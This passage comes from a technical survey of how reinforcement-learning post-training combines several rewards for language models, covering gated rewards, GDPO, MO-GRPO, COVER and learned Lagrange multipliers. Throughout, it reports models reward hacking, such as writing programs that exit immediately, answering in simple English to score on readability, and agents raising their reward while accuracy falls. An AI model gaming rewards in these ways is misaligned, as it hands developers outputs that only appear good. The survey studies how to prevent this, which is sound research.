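where the anchor is the reward that must be earned first. With one other reward and $\lambda = 1$, this is half the gated reward that Liu and colleagues used for response length, and GRPO's standardization removes the difference. The new part is a procedure for choosing the anchor.

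Li and colleagues choose the anchor reward by training the policy briefly on each reward alone and picking the one that moves the policy least, measured by KL divergence per token. The reasoning is that a shortcut usually consists of responses that the original model would almost never write, such as the same answer to every question. In the mathematics tests, the easy rewards moved the policy between 2.8 and 23 times as far as correctness did, so the procedure selected the right reward each time. It could fail elsewhere, because a reward that every response already earns would move the policy least of all but be useless as an anchor. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a small movement does not guarantee agreement with the true goal. A developer who already knows which reward matters most can skip the procedure.

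The gate also worked on programming tasks. When a reward for programs that finish within 3 milliseconds was added to the reward for correctness, Qwen3-4B learned to write programs that exit immediately, and it solved 10.8 percent of the problems. With the gate, it solved 58.5 percent, about the same as with the correctness reward alone.

*What Does Post-Training Change in Multilingual Reasoning?* (2026) found a similar problem when training added a reward for reasoning in the user's language to the reward for correctness. Between 44 and 82 percent of the total reward went to wrong answers.

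### An agent with five rewards

The same failure can develop more slowly in an agent, a model that takes actions such as running searches. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a 4-billion-parameter agent that answered questions by searching Wikipedia. Its reward was a weighted sum of five parts. Two rewarded word overlap with the correct answer and *grounding*, meaning that the retrieved passages supported the answer. The other three penalized using many searches, repeating a search and writing a malformed search command.

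At step 500, the agent answered an average of 26.8 percent of held-out questions exactly right. By step 1,000, the training score had reached about 0.50 and grounding about 88 percent, but accuracy had fallen to 19.9 percent. Verma places the split between reward and accuracy at step 1,302, when the run collapsed into overlong, cut-off responses, but these figures show that accuracy began to decline at least 300 steps earlier. Doubling the maximum length did not prevent another collapse at step 1,416.

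Verma then multiplied the other four parts by a gate that depends on the overlap score $F$:

$$R = F + F\,\sigma(F)\,\big(\text{grounding} - \text{penalties}\big)$$

The factor $F\sigma(F)$ is 0 for a completely wrong answer, 0.31 when $F$ is 0.5, and 0.73 for a perfect answer. If grounding minus penalties comes to 0.4, a completely wrong answer earned 0.4 points under the old sum but earns none under the gated reward. Because the factor increases gradually with $F$, an almost correct answer still earns some credit for good searching. But the gate also removes the penalties from completely wrong answers, so an agent that gets the answer completely wrong isn't penalized for running a dozen pointless searches.

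A comparison run of this design without the gate did not collapse, but it performed worse. The run without the grounding reward ran out of memory, the run without the search penalty was paused early, and the run without the repetition penalty had not started. Two evaluations of the best agent, each with 500 questions per dataset, averaged 30.8 and 23.1 percent, and Verma had not found out why they differed. The account is useful as a detailed case, but it does not establish how large the effect is.

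### Whether adding rewards prevents overoptimization

In the same project, an agent trained on word overlap alone collapsed at about step 600, while agents trained on all five parts of the reward continued past that point. Verma suggests that different rewards stop providing a useful signal at different times, so at least one usually remains. This helps only if the rewards measure different things, because closely correlated rewards stop being useful at about the same time.

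*Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (Liang, Zhang and Yang, 2026) tested the idea more directly by training image models on GenEval, which checks whether a picture contains the requested objects in the right number and color. Models trained with GenEval alone soon learned to draw the objects with simplified or missing backgrounds. Adding the human-preference reward HPS restored much of the background and kept the objects correct.

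The second reward delayed the problem and made it milder, but did not remove it. The shortcuts could still dominate after long enough training, so Liang and colleagues also recommend stopping early. A KL penalty only slowed the process. At similar rewards, models trained with and without the penalty exploited GenEval in much the same way, consistent with Gao and colleagues' findings for text.

Joint training also lowered each score. When Stable Diffusion 3.5 trained on GenEval, HPS and CLIP together, its GenEval score was 0.924, compared with 0.976 when it trained on GenEval alone, and its HPS score was 0.313 instead of 0.364. The evidence that images looked better consists of example pictures, not human ratings.

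The covariance law helps explain the delay. It applies to any measurable quality, even one that is not part of the reward, so true quality starts to fall when its covariance with the total reward turns negative. Suppose this covariance is −0.02 when GenEval is the only reward. If HPS has a covariance of 0.05 with true quality, adding it with a weight of 0.5 raises the covariance with the total reward to 0.005, and quality rises. As the policy finds images that satisfy both rewards without being good, the covariance between HPS and true quality might drop to 0.02. The covariance with the total reward is then −0.01, and quality falls again. A brevity reward does not protect against bare guesses in this way, because they score highly on brevity too.

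Several rewards for the same quality protect less if they share errors. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that averaging reward models reduces reward hacking by bringing the average closer to the true reward. The benefit is largest when the models' errors are independent. If each of $n$ judges has errors with variance $v$, and the errors of any two have correlation $\kappa$, the average has an error variance of

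$$v\left(\kappa + \frac{1-\kappa}{n}\right)$$

If the judges' errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging four judges reduces the error variance by 37.5 percent, and no number of judges can reduce it by more than half. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) warns that judges trained on related data often share errors, and that optimization exploits them.

In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), the reward was the average verdict of four language model judges, from different developers, on whether a solution to a GSM8K problem was correct. Accuracy improved at first, but with longer training it declined while the average verdict kept rising. Much the same had happened with a single judge.

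## Can weights adapt without thresholds?

Constraints and gates require a developer to decide how much of a reward is enough. Other methods avoid this decision by adjusting each reward's influence during training. They base the adjustment on how much the reward's scores vary, how much it changes the policy's parameters, or how much each update improves it.

### Different rewards, same advantage

The simplest adjustment concerns scale. GRPO adds the rewards together before dividing by the group's standard deviation, and Liu and colleagues show that this order loses information. Suppose two responses to a prompt can each earn two rewards of 1 point. If the first earns nothing and the second earns one reward, their advantages are −0.71 and 0.71. If the second earns both rewards, the advantages are exactly the same. (These figures use the sample standard deviation, as theirs do.)

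In a larger group, GRPO also treats all responses with the same total alike:

| Response | Correct | Short | Total | GRPO advantage | GDPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.50 | −1.37 |

GDPO, which Liu and colleagues introduced in January 2026, standardizes each reward within the group and then adds the results:

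$$A_j = \sum_i w_i\, \frac{r_{i,j} - \text{mean}(r_i)}{\text{std}(r_i)}$$

where $r_{i,j}$ is reward $i$ for response $j$. In the table, A gets 1.50 for correctness and −0.87 for length. It comes out ahead of B because only one response was correct, so correctness varied less and each point of it counts for more. In the two-response example, earning both rewards now gives an advantage of 1.41 instead of 0.71. A final step standardizes the sums across the whole batch, which keeps updates from growing as developers add rewards. Without that step, some runs failed to converge.

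GDPO gives different advantages to responses with equal total reward less often than Liu and colleagues suggest. In one of their examples, two responses earn only the first reward and a third earns only the second, and they state that GDPO gives these responses nonzero advantages. With equal weights, all three advantages are zero, because the two standardized rewards are negatives of each other and cancel. Responses with equal totals get different advantages only if the rewards have different standard deviations or weights.

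### Results with GDPO

The table compares the two algorithms on tasks with two or three rewards. The mathematics figures are averages over five benchmarks, and the coding figures are averages over four. For tool use, the score for the second goal measures correct formatting, so higher is better. For the other tasks, it is the share of responses over 4,000 tokens, so lower is better.

| Task and model | Accuracy, GRPO | Accuracy, GDPO | Second goal, GRPO | Second goal, GDPO |
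|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 30.2% | 32.8% | 76.3% | 80.7% |
| Tool use, Qwen2.5-3B | 39.2% | 40.9% | 81.6% | 82.2% |
| Mathematics, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 51.8% | 55.0% | 4.0% | 2.4% |
| Mathematics, Qwen3-4B | 70.6% | 70.9% | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| Coding, two rewards, DeepSeek-R1-7B | 60.9% | 63.4% | 12.3% | 12.1% |
| Coding, three rewards, DeepSeek-R1-7B | 61.9% | 62.0% | 15.5% | 12.1% |

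With the third coding reward, which favors programs that run without errors, GDPO also lowered the share of programs with bugs from 14.2 to 12.8 percent. The smallest model gained the most in mathematics. Its correctness reward began to fall after about 400 steps of GRPO but kept rising with GDPO. Neither algorithm prevented the early loss of correctness that led Liu and colleagues to test a gate.

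In the tool-use test, GRPO without the division by the standard deviation matched GDPO's correctness reward in training, but none of its test responses had the correct format. This is probably because the correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3 and the format reward only from 0 to 1. Without the division, groups of responses that differ only in format produce small updates.

Tests by other researchers are less uniform. *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) trained an image model on faithfulness to the prompt and on a preference score. It reports that training on either reward alone lowered the other, while GDPO raised both. In *BalCapRL*, Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) found that GDPO improved on GRPO for image captions scored on precision, coverage and language.

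*CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) compared the algorithms on coding with seven rewards. GDPO's average pass rate was within 0.2 points of GRPO's for models of 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, and 1.6 points higher at 7 billion. The paper's own method, also called CorrGRPO, did better than both at every size, beating GDPO by 1.0 to 2.6 points. It keeps GRPO's plain sum of rewards and changes only the divisor. The variance of a sum adds up the covariances between all pairs of rewards, so one reward with a large scale can dominate it. CorrGRPO replaces the covariances with correlations, which have no scale. It still gives equal advantages to responses with equal totals, so telling those responses apart was probably not what mattered most in this test.

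### Rewards with unequal variance

Four months before GDPO, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, had proposed the same separate standardization, without the final step across the batch. Their concern was that GRPO follows whichever reward varies most. If the rewards are uncorrelated, the correlation between reward $i$ and GRPO's advantage is

$$\frac{\sigma_i}{\sigma}$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the reward's standard deviation and $\sigma$ that of the total. With standard deviations of 1 and 5, the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98, so the advantage barely reflects the first reward. After separate standardization, each of $K$ uncorrelated rewards has a correlation of $1/\sqrt{K}$, or 0.71 with two rewards.

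Rewards that repeat one another still count more than once. If two of three rewards are identical and the third is unrelated, each of the identical rewards has a correlation of 0.89 with the combined reward, while the third has a correlation of 0.45.

Ichihara and colleagues tested this on translation from English into easily readable Japanese. BLEURT was the reward for accuracy, and a second reward, which varied more, measured readability. With GRPO, Llama-3.2-3B learned to raise readability by answering in simple English. Readability rose from 0.67 to 0.90 while BLEURT fell from 0.65 to 0.60, and GPT-4o-mini chose the trained model's outputs over the original model's only 35.6 percent of the time. With MO-GRPO, readability was 0.69 and BLEURT was 0.66, and GPT-4o-mini chose the trained model's outputs 68.8 percent of the time.

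The same thing happened with Chinese. The share of output in another language rose from 14.7 percent to 68.7 percent with GRPO but fell to 5.6 percent with MO-GRPO. Penalizing such output directly worked just as well. It reduced GRPO's share to 1.2 percent and left MO-GRPO only 2.5 points ahead in the judge's preferences. In the Japanese test, measuring each reward's mean and spread once, before training, also prevented the problem. Ichihara and colleagues concluded that scaling the rewards reasonably matters more than recalculating the scale for every group.

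Giving two rewards equal influence can also leave both scores almost unchanged, as happened with MO-GRPO when one reward favored long answers and the other favored a set length. Ichihara and colleagues consider this the right outcome for conflicting rewards, but acknowledge that equal influence is a poor choice when one reward matters more, as safety does compared with style, or when one reward model is less reliable.

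### Amplifying rewards that hardly vary

As in Constrained GRPO, standardizing each reward separately magnifies any reward that varies little, including one the policy almost always earns. If 8 of 16 responses are correct and 15 have the right format, the standard deviations are 0.52 and 0.25, so being correct adds 1.9 to a response's standardized score and having the right format adds 4.0. A correct answer in the wrong format then scores lower than a wrong answer in the right format, although their totals were equal before standardization.

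Small differences may also be mostly noise. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that with GRPO's normalization, the noise in a prompt's gradient estimate has a lower bound inversely proportional to the variance of the prompt's reward. The proof concerns a single reward, but standardizing each reward separately also means dividing by a small number whenever one of them hardly varies.

Verma tried four variants of GDPO on the search agent with five rewards, and none did better than the gated reward. Verma thinks this is because standardizing every reward dilutes the signal for correct answers. The evidence is limited because one variant was unstable and another ran out of memory.

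Ranking responses avoids the amplification. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (Song, Wu and colleagues, 2026) replaced each standardized reward with the response's rank in its group, rescaled to run from −1 to 1, with tied responses sharing their middle rank. For a reward of 0 or 1 in a group of 16, a success scores 1.07 higher than a failure, however common successes are. In the example, correctness and format would count equally again. For an agent trained to talk with dementia patients, switching GDPO to ranks raised a quality-of-care score from 0.74 to 0.77.

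### Weights that follow the gradient

Constrained GRPO also standardizes rewards separately, but then weights them with learned multipliers that respond to thresholds. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents two methods that adapt the weights using signals that need no threshold, one for developers who already have preferred weights and one for those who don't.

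The version for developers who do keeps those weights and multiplies the total reward by

$$0.5 + 1.5\tanh(\Delta \mathrm{HV})$$

where $\Delta \mathrm{HV}$ is the increase in *hypervolume*, the volume of all score combinations that some model from the run has matched or beaten. Suppose earlier models scored 60 percent on accuracy with 80 percent on clarity, and 80 percent with 50 percent. A new model with 75 and 70 percent adds 0.03 to the area they cover, so the multiplier is 0.545. A model that added nothing would get 0.5.

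This method gives extra reward for new trade-offs but never changes the relative weights of the individual rewards. In standard GRPO it should have no effect, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels any factor common to the group. Lu and colleagues compared it with fixed weights for three algorithms and three sets of weights, training Qwen3-8B on MATH-500 for accuracy, conciseness and clarity. The method beat fixed weights on all three qualities in four of the nine comparisons. One of those four used GRPO, so that gain probably came from chance or another detail of the training.

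The gradient-based version does change the weights. If $\nabla J_i$ is the direction in which the policy's parameters would move to raise reward $i$, the signal for that reward is

$$I_i = \|\nabla J_i\|^2 + \sum_{k \ne i} \langle \nabla J_i, \nabla J_k \rangle$$

The first term is large if the reward can still strongly influence the policy, and the second is large if raising that reward also raises the others. At each step the method multiplies weight $i$ by $\exp(\eta I_i/\mu)$, where $\eta$ is a learning rate and $\mu$ a constant, then rescales the weights to sum to 1. For example, if the weights start equal, $\eta/\mu$ is 0.5, and the signals are 0.6 for accuracy, 0.1 for conciseness and 0.5 for clarity, the new weights are 0.37, 0.29 and 0.35. The learning rate shrinks over time, which keeps any one weight from dominating completely.

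In training, the weight on conciseness soon fell to about 0.2, and most of the lost weight went to accuracy. Conciseness is quick to learn, so its gradient shrinks early. But a reward that no response earns has no gradient either, so the method can also give a reward too little weight because it is too hard to earn.

Lu and colleagues report averages over the models in each run that no other model from it beat on every quality.

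| Training with GRPO | Accuracy | Length in tokens | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights favoring accuracy | 83.6% | 831 | 94.8% |
| Equal fixed weights | 83.0% | 861 | 96.0% |
| Fixed weights favoring conciseness and clarity | 83.5% | 842 | 95.0% |
| Gradient-based weights | 83.6% | 650 | 98.0% |

Across three algorithms, training took an average of 6.1 fewer steps, out of about 70, to reach these models. However, the runs in the table used a decaying learning rate. In the hypervolume experiments, which kept it constant, fixed weights favoring conciseness and clarity gave almost the same result, with 83.7 percent accuracy, 650 tokens and 97.0 percent clarity. The learning rate schedule therefore mattered about as much as the adaptive weights.

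The gains also depend on the model. With Ministral-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, shorter answers were consistently less accurate, and neither method helped much. The later decline in accuracy on Qwen2.5-7B also occurred with the gradient-based method. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, Lu and Jiang found that this method ended at 36.1 percent accuracy, compared with 35.9 percent for equal fixed weights.

### The COVER controller

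Lu and Jiang based their own method, COVER, on the covariance law. COVER measures the covariance between each reward and the strength with which the latest update raised or lowered each response. Since one batch gives a noisy estimate $c$, it keeps a running average $\bar c$ and compares this with a target $c^*$:

$$\bar c \leftarrow (1-\tau)\,\bar c + \tau c, \qquad u \leftarrow u + \eta \max(0,\; c^* - \bar c), \qquad w = e^u$$

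where $\tau$ sets how quickly the average changes, $\eta$ is a step size and $w$ is the reward's weight. The target concerns how strongly training favors a reward, not the score it should reach. The rule is one-sided, so a weight can rise but never fall. With a target of 0.40, an average of 0.10 and a step size of 0.05, the weight grows by 1.5 percent per step. After 50 such steps it has doubled, and if the other two weights have stayed the same, its share has gone from 33 to 51 percent.

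Lu and Jiang varied the target for accuracy in training Qwen2.5-1.5B on MATH-500. Each row averages three runs.

| Covariance target | Final share of weight on accuracy | Final accuracy | Fall from peak accuracy | Conciseness | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed weights) | 33% | 0.358 | 0.149 | 0.959 | 116 |
| 0.15 | 38% | 0.351 | 0.165 | 0.979 | 106 |
| 0.20 | 46% | 0.389 | 0.128 | 0.946 | 118 |
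| 0.30 | 61% | 0.383 | 0.117 | 0.863 | 142 |
| 0.40 | 74% | 0.435 | 0.101 | 0.859 | 189 |

A high target delayed and reduced the fall in accuracy but also reduced conciseness, and accuracy still ended well below the 0.535 from training on accuracy alone. The running average was usually between 0.05 and 0.16, so targets of 0.20 and above were out of reach and the weight on accuracy rose at every step. At the settings that helped, COVER worked more like a schedule of rising weights than a controller that stops once it reaches the target.

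COVER needs time to work. On the programming problems, where the pass rate fell gradually, it raised the final rate from 42.4 to 47.5 percent, while conciseness dropped from 0.864 to 0.720. On XSum, coverage lost nearly half its value within ten steps, by which time its weight had risen only from 33 to 35 percent of the total. Coverage ended at 0.053, against 0.054 with fixed weights. Lu and Jiang acknowledge that raising a weight does not restore an objective that has collapsed.

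The best target also changed with model size. On Qwen2.5-7B, final accuracy was 0.299 with fixed weights and 0.449 with a target of 0.10. A target of 0.40 had worked best on the smaller model, but on this one average accuracy had fallen to 0.160 at step 210, and the three runs differed widely.

A reward can have low covariance because it is already near its maximum and has little to gain from more weight. On a safety dataset, the harmlessness score was already 0.999 before training, so it hardly varied and its covariance was close to zero. COVER still raised the reward's weight at every step, from 0.33 to 2.25.

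### No ceiling and no floor

None of these methods stops a reward from rising past its proxy point. In Moskovitz and colleagues' dialogue experiment, the joint proxy point for METEOR was 0.23. If three responses have METEOR scores of 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20, GDPO standardizes them to −1, 0 and 1. It gives the same values to scores of 0.30, 0.31 and 0.32, so the pressure to raise METEOR is as strong above the proxy point as below it, whereas a Lagrange multiplier would have fallen by the time scores reached 0.30.

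The other signals can make overoptimization worse. If the policy learns to exploit a reward model, that reward may have a large gradient, and gradient-based weighting then raises its weight. COVER responds to slow progress in the same way whether the reward has stalled too early or has reached the level where it should stop.

Balanced weights do not set a minimum either. Suppose one of four responses breaks a safety rule but is the only one to complete the task and the only one with the right tone. GDPO gives it 1.5 for the task, 1.5 for tone and −1.5 for safety. Its total is 1.5 and each safe response's total is −0.5, so training makes the violation more likely.

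Song and colleagues measured this problem in their dementia-care agent, a 9-billion-parameter model. An AI judge marked a conversation as a violation if, for example, the agent endorsed something unsafe or coerced a patient who was becoming more upset. GRPO left violations in 11.5 percent of test conversations and GDPO in 7.6 percent. They then added a veto that replaces a violating conversation's total with a fixed negative advantage, $-\lambda$, so success on other rewards cannot make up for the violation. They state that this ranks every violation below every safe conversation in its group, but that is true only if $\lambda$ is more than 5, since a safe conversation can score as low as −5 under their formula.

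Adding only the veto to GDPO cut violations to 2.8 percent and lowered the quality of care from 0.74 to 0.72. When the agent also had rank normalization and a reward for calming the patient at each turn, the veto cut violations from 6.8 to 2.1 percent and quality stayed at 0.82.

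## Do learned weights beat well-tuned fixed weights?

Once constrained training reaches its solution, each Lagrange multiplier stays constant. The final policy then maximizes a weighted sum of rewards, so a developer who knew those constants could have used them as fixed weights from the start. Several studies nevertheless report better policies from learned weights than from any of the fixed weights tested. Either real training differs from this ideal case enough to affect the results, or the researchers tested too few fixed weights.

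### When fixed weights are enough

Let $J(\pi)$ be the objective, including its KL penalty, and $v(\pi)$ the average of a reward that must reach the threshold $\theta$. Call the best policy that meets the threshold $\pi^*$ and its multiplier $\mu^*$. If the problem is concave and at least one policy exceeds the threshold, every policy $\pi$ satisfies

$$J(\pi) + \mu^*\big(v(\pi) - \theta\big) \;\le\; J(\pi^*) + \mu^*\big(v(\pi^*) - \theta\big)$$

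The term $\mu^*\theta$ appears on both sides and cancels, so no policy has a higher $J + \mu^* v$ than $\pi^*$. Training on that fixed sum leads to $\pi^*$ unless another policy ties with it.

With the KL penalty, two different policies cannot tie for the highest score. Average rewards are linear in the response probabilities, and the penalty adds curvature, so an equal mixture of two different policies scores higher than the average of their scores. If two policies tied for first place, their mixture would beat both. Li and colleagues explain that this holds when training can set the probability of every response separately.

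In this ideal case, any policy trained with a learned multiplier could also be trained with some choice of fixed weights. If a developer trained with many fixed weights and plotted helpfulness against safety, a policy trained with a learned multiplier would lie on the resulting curve.

### Where the argument breaks down

Without a KL penalty, sometimes no fixed weight makes the best constrained policy the only optimum. Suppose a policy can either answer a request, for a helpfulness of 1 and a harm of 1, or refuse, for 0 on both. If average harm may not exceed 0.3, the best policy answers 30 percent of the time. If the objective is instead helpfulness minus a fixed weight times harm, the best policy always answers when the weight is below 1 and always refuses when it is above 1. At exactly 1, every mixture of answering and refusing scores zero, so the objective doesn't favor 30 percent over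 any other rate.

Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, give an example in which no weighted sum of the rewards leads to the desired policy, and ordinary multiplier training also fails. Their method gives the policy the current multipliers as an input and keeps updating them while the policy acts, so the changing multipliers produce the right mixture of behavior. The method would therefore not work if the multipliers were frozen after training.

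A KL penalty makes the solution unique, but if the penalty is weak, the solution is still very sensitive to the weight. Suppose the reference policy answers half the time. With a KL coefficient of 0.1, a weight of 1.085 on harm makes the trained policy answer the required 30 percent of the time, and a weight 0.02 too high or too low gives 26 or 34 percent. With a coefficient of 0.01, the right weight is 1.008, and the same errors give 5 or 76 percent. A multiplier that responds to the measured harm can correct such an error during training.

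The argument also assumes concavity, which a neural network's parameters do not provide. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, illustrate the problem with one variable. The task is to make $\cos x$ as small as possible, for $x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$, while keeping $\sin x$ at or below 0.5. The answer is $x = \pi/6$. The weighted sum is

$$\cos x + c \sin x$$

For any $c$ below 1, the weighted sum is smallest at $\pi/2$, where $\sin x$ is 1 and exceeds the limit. For any $c$ above 1, it is smallest at 0, where $\sin x$ is far below the limit and $\cos x$ is at its maximum. No value of $c$ gives the right answer, not even the true multiplier, 0.577.

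Learning the multiplier is not enough here either, because plain alternating updates fail to converge. To make the method succeed at every limit they tested, Ramirez and colleagues had to add a large enough proportional term, the same kind of correction that PID control uses to stop oscillations.

It is unclear how often this problem arises in language models. They sample their responses at random, and a policy that could randomly mix any two behaviors would have no such gaps between the trade-offs it can reach. But a network may be unable to represent some mixtures, or training may fail to find them.

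### What learning adds

Even when a suitable fixed weight exists, finding it can take several training runs. In one of Ramirez and colleagues' examples, half of a network's parameters had to be zero, and the search for the right penalty took seven runs. A learned multiplier can solve the same problem in one run.

In another example, a classifier's average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70 percent. Ramirez and colleagues tried the same 20 values, spread over six orders of magnitude, as fixed penalties and as step sizes for the multiplier. Fifteen of the step sizes brought the average within a percentage point of the target, but none of the penalties did. The learned version reached 84 percent accuracy, compared with 74 percent for the fixed penalty closest to the target. However, each penalty was about twice the one before, and they acknowledge that a finer search between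 1 and 2.15 might well have found a suitable value.

These were small classifiers, but weights are hard to choose in other settings too. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tried a range of fixed multipliers on eight tasks, none involving language models, and found that the balance between reward and cost was highly sensitive to the multiplier.

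How many training runs learned weights save depends on where the threshold comes from. Finding a threshold set by a legal or product requirement requires no training runs, but finding a proxy point may take as many as searching for fixed weights.

Ramirez and colleagues also argue that thresholds make developers more accountable. Someone can check whether a model meets a stated safety level, and lowering that level is more visible than lowering a penalty, which can pass for routine tuning. But a company could publish the required level and then adjust fixed weights until its model met it. Ramirez and colleagues accept fixed penalties for preferences that have no clear minimum.

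Learned weights may also help because they can change during a run. If the policy never reaches the best solution for its current weights, the order in which training emphasizes the rewards can affect the final policy. This is the only way learned weights could beat the best fixed weights in the concave case, and whether it happens has to be tested experimentally.

### Equal budgets in the dialogue experiment

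Moskovitz and colleagues gave the fixed-weight and learned-weight methods the same tuning budget. They used ten runs to choose the fixed weights for ordinary PPO, ten to choose those for PPO-SAT, and ten to find the proxy points for the constrained methods. They then trained each method with five random seeds. The two methods that minimize KL divergence subject to reward thresholds, µ-PPO and ξ-PPO, scored highest in evaluation.

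This comparison changed the objective as well as the weights, since ordinary PPO maximizes the rewards instead of aiming for thresholds. Two other methods each changed only one of these. PPO-SAT aims for the thresholds with fixed weights, while All-PPO learns its weights but still maximizes the rewards. Neither did as well as µ-PPO or ξ-PPO, but both had other problems, so their results do not show that thresholds and learned weights are both necessary.

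Moskovitz and colleagues then trained ordinary PPO and ξ-PPO for three times as long, with three seeds each and the settings chosen for the shorter runs. ξ-PPO's evaluation score was more stable. This suggests that the fixed-weight policy was still changing at the end of the original run, and that its weights suited that stopping time. A developer who planned a longer run could tune the weights for it, but each trial would take three times as much compute.

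### Seven weights for safety

Dai and colleagues compared Safe RLHF's learned multiplier with fixed weights of 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100 on the harm score. GPT-4 judged each trained model's responses against those of Alpaca-7B, the starting model. Weights of 5 or more improved harmlessness at the expense of helpfulness, and weights of 0.5 or less did the opposite. Weights of 1 and 2 balanced the two better, but still improved the model less than Safe RLHF did.

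Safe RLHF is the most direct challenge to the equivalence argument, because its result appears to lie beyond the curve traced by the fixed weights. Its learned multiplier started at 1 and fell as the policy became safer, so emphasizing safety more at first and less later may have helped.

A difference in the KL penalty could explain some of the other results. Safe RLHF divides its combined signal by 1 plus the multiplier, but the formula for the fixed-weight reward does not include this division. If the fixed-weight runs used an ordinary KL penalty, a weight of 100 would have made the penalty very small relative to the rewards. This would matter much less at weights of 1 and 2, where Safe RLHF still did better.

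The comparison of seven runs against one also leaves some doubt, because GPT-4, the judge, may have favored the safest model. Automatic judges have trouble separating helpfulness from harmlessness. GPT-4 does have the advantage of being independent of the reward models used in training.

### Fixed weights that made driving worse

Girgis and colleagues tested two sets of fixed weights in their driving experiment. One set gave equal weight to avoiding collisions, staying on the drivable area, driving in the right direction, and general driving quality. The other was based on the starting model's weaknesses and put 80 percent of the weight on the drivable area, 10 percent on collisions, and 5 percent on each of the other two. The overall score is zero for any scene in which the car breaks a safety rule. The last two columns are for real scenes.

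| Training | Overall score, real scenes | Overall score, synthetic scenes | Stayed on drivable area | Progress along route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.651 | 0.444 | 78.9% | 0.836 |
| Equal fixed weights | 0.490 | 0.370 | 66.1% | 0.954 |
| Fixed weights favoring the drivable area | 0.623 | 0.385 | 76.5% | 0.890 |
| Overall score as the reward | 0.612 | 0.381 | 80.0% | 0.944 |
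| Learned multipliers | 0.774 | 0.516 | 92.8% | 0.796 |

Both sets of fixed weights left the model worse than before reinforcement learning. The policies made more progress along the route but broke more safety rules. Even with 80 percent of the weight on staying in the drivable area, compliance with that rule fell slightly. The learned multipliers had the opposite effect, with some loss of progress and a large gain in compliance.

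Training on the overall score, which works like a strict gate, did no better than the second set of fixed weights. According to Girgis and colleagues, this is because the score gives no useful signal when a response breaks any rule.

The experiment tested only two sets of fixed weights. A fixed sum with 2 percent of its weight on driving quality, for example, might have kept the car on the drivable area as well as the learned multipliers did. The experiment shows that reasonable guesses can fail badly, which is a practical reason to learn the weights, but it does not show that no fixed weights would have worked well.

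In the school mathematics test, Girgis and colleagues also compared their method with GDPO, which uses fixed weights. Learned multipliers gave more correct answers at all three model sizes: 71.2 percent against 62.9, 80.2 against 77.0, and 88.7 against 76.8. For the smallest model, both methods produced answers of about 295 tokens, so longer answers cannot explain the gain. For the largest, answers averaged 257 tokens with learned multipliers and 127 with GDPO. A GDPO run with less weight on brevity might have closed some of the accuracy gap at that size.

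### Nine algorithms on the same tasks

The broadest comparison is by Lu and Jiang (2026), who tested nine established ways of combining objectives and their own method, COVER. Five of the nine work on the rewards, including the fixed sum and the Lagrangian method, and four work on the gradients. They used each of the ten methods to train three small models on MATH-500 for accuracy, clarity and conciseness, with one run per method and model.

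Of these 30 runs, 19 showed interference, almost all of them on Qwen2.5 models. Under every method except one that barely changed the model, the accuracy of the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B rose from 0.48 before training to a peak between 0.53 and 0.58, then fell to between 0.38 and 0.46 by the end. Replacing fixed weights with adaptive ones therefore did not solve the problem on this model.

On the base version of Qwen2.5-1.5B, the Lagrangian method ended with an accuracy of about 0.44, compared with 0.42 for COVER, but its responses were three to four times as long. Accuracy and brevity conflict on this model, so the Lagrangian method may just have reached a different trade-off between them. A fixed weighted sum with more weight on accuracy might have reached the same one.

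Fixed weights compared least favorably on Qwen3-1.7B, where eight of the ten methods improved all three qualities without interference, one failed to learn, and only the fixed sum showed interference. Its accuracy fell by 0.20 from its peak as its responses shrank to about 210 tokens. COVER lost only 0.04 and finished at 0.65, the highest accuracy of any method. But when Lu and Jiang repeated the comparison with GRPO, the fixed sum showed no interference on this model and tied COVER at 0.62. The choice of reinforcement learning algorithm therefore mattered as much as the choice of weights.

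Lu and Jiang gave the fixed sum equal weights and did not tune them for MATH-500, but they tried six targets for COVER on Qwen2.5-1.5B. At the best target, COVER's weight on accuracy reached 74 percent of the total. They did not test a fixed sum with that share on accuracy.

### An instruction-following test that favors the fixed sum

The same study includes a better test of fixed weights on IFEval, where Qwen2.5-1.5B had to follow precise instructions while scoring well on helpfulness and conciseness. Lu and Jiang tried several sets of fixed weights. The table lists the weights for helpfulness, instructions and conciseness, in that order.

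| Weights | Helpfulness | Instructions followed | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal and fixed | 0.715 | 0.693 | 0.904 |
| Fixed at 0.34, 0.35 and 0.31 | 0.764 | 0.676 | 0.863 |
| Fixed at 0.55, 0.25 and 0.20 | 0.993 | 0.612 | 0.957 |
| Adapted by COVER | 0.729 | 0.714 | 0.890 |
| Learned by the Lagrangian method | 0.736 | 0.755 | 0.582 |

Only three of the ten methods kept every score above 0.69: the equal fixed sum, COVER, and the gradient-based weights from Lu's earlier work. These three differed by at most 0.03 on any score. The Lagrangian method followed the most instructions but missed its conciseness threshold of 0.85 by a wide margin. Two other methods collapsed, one into single-token responses and the other into maximum-length responses.

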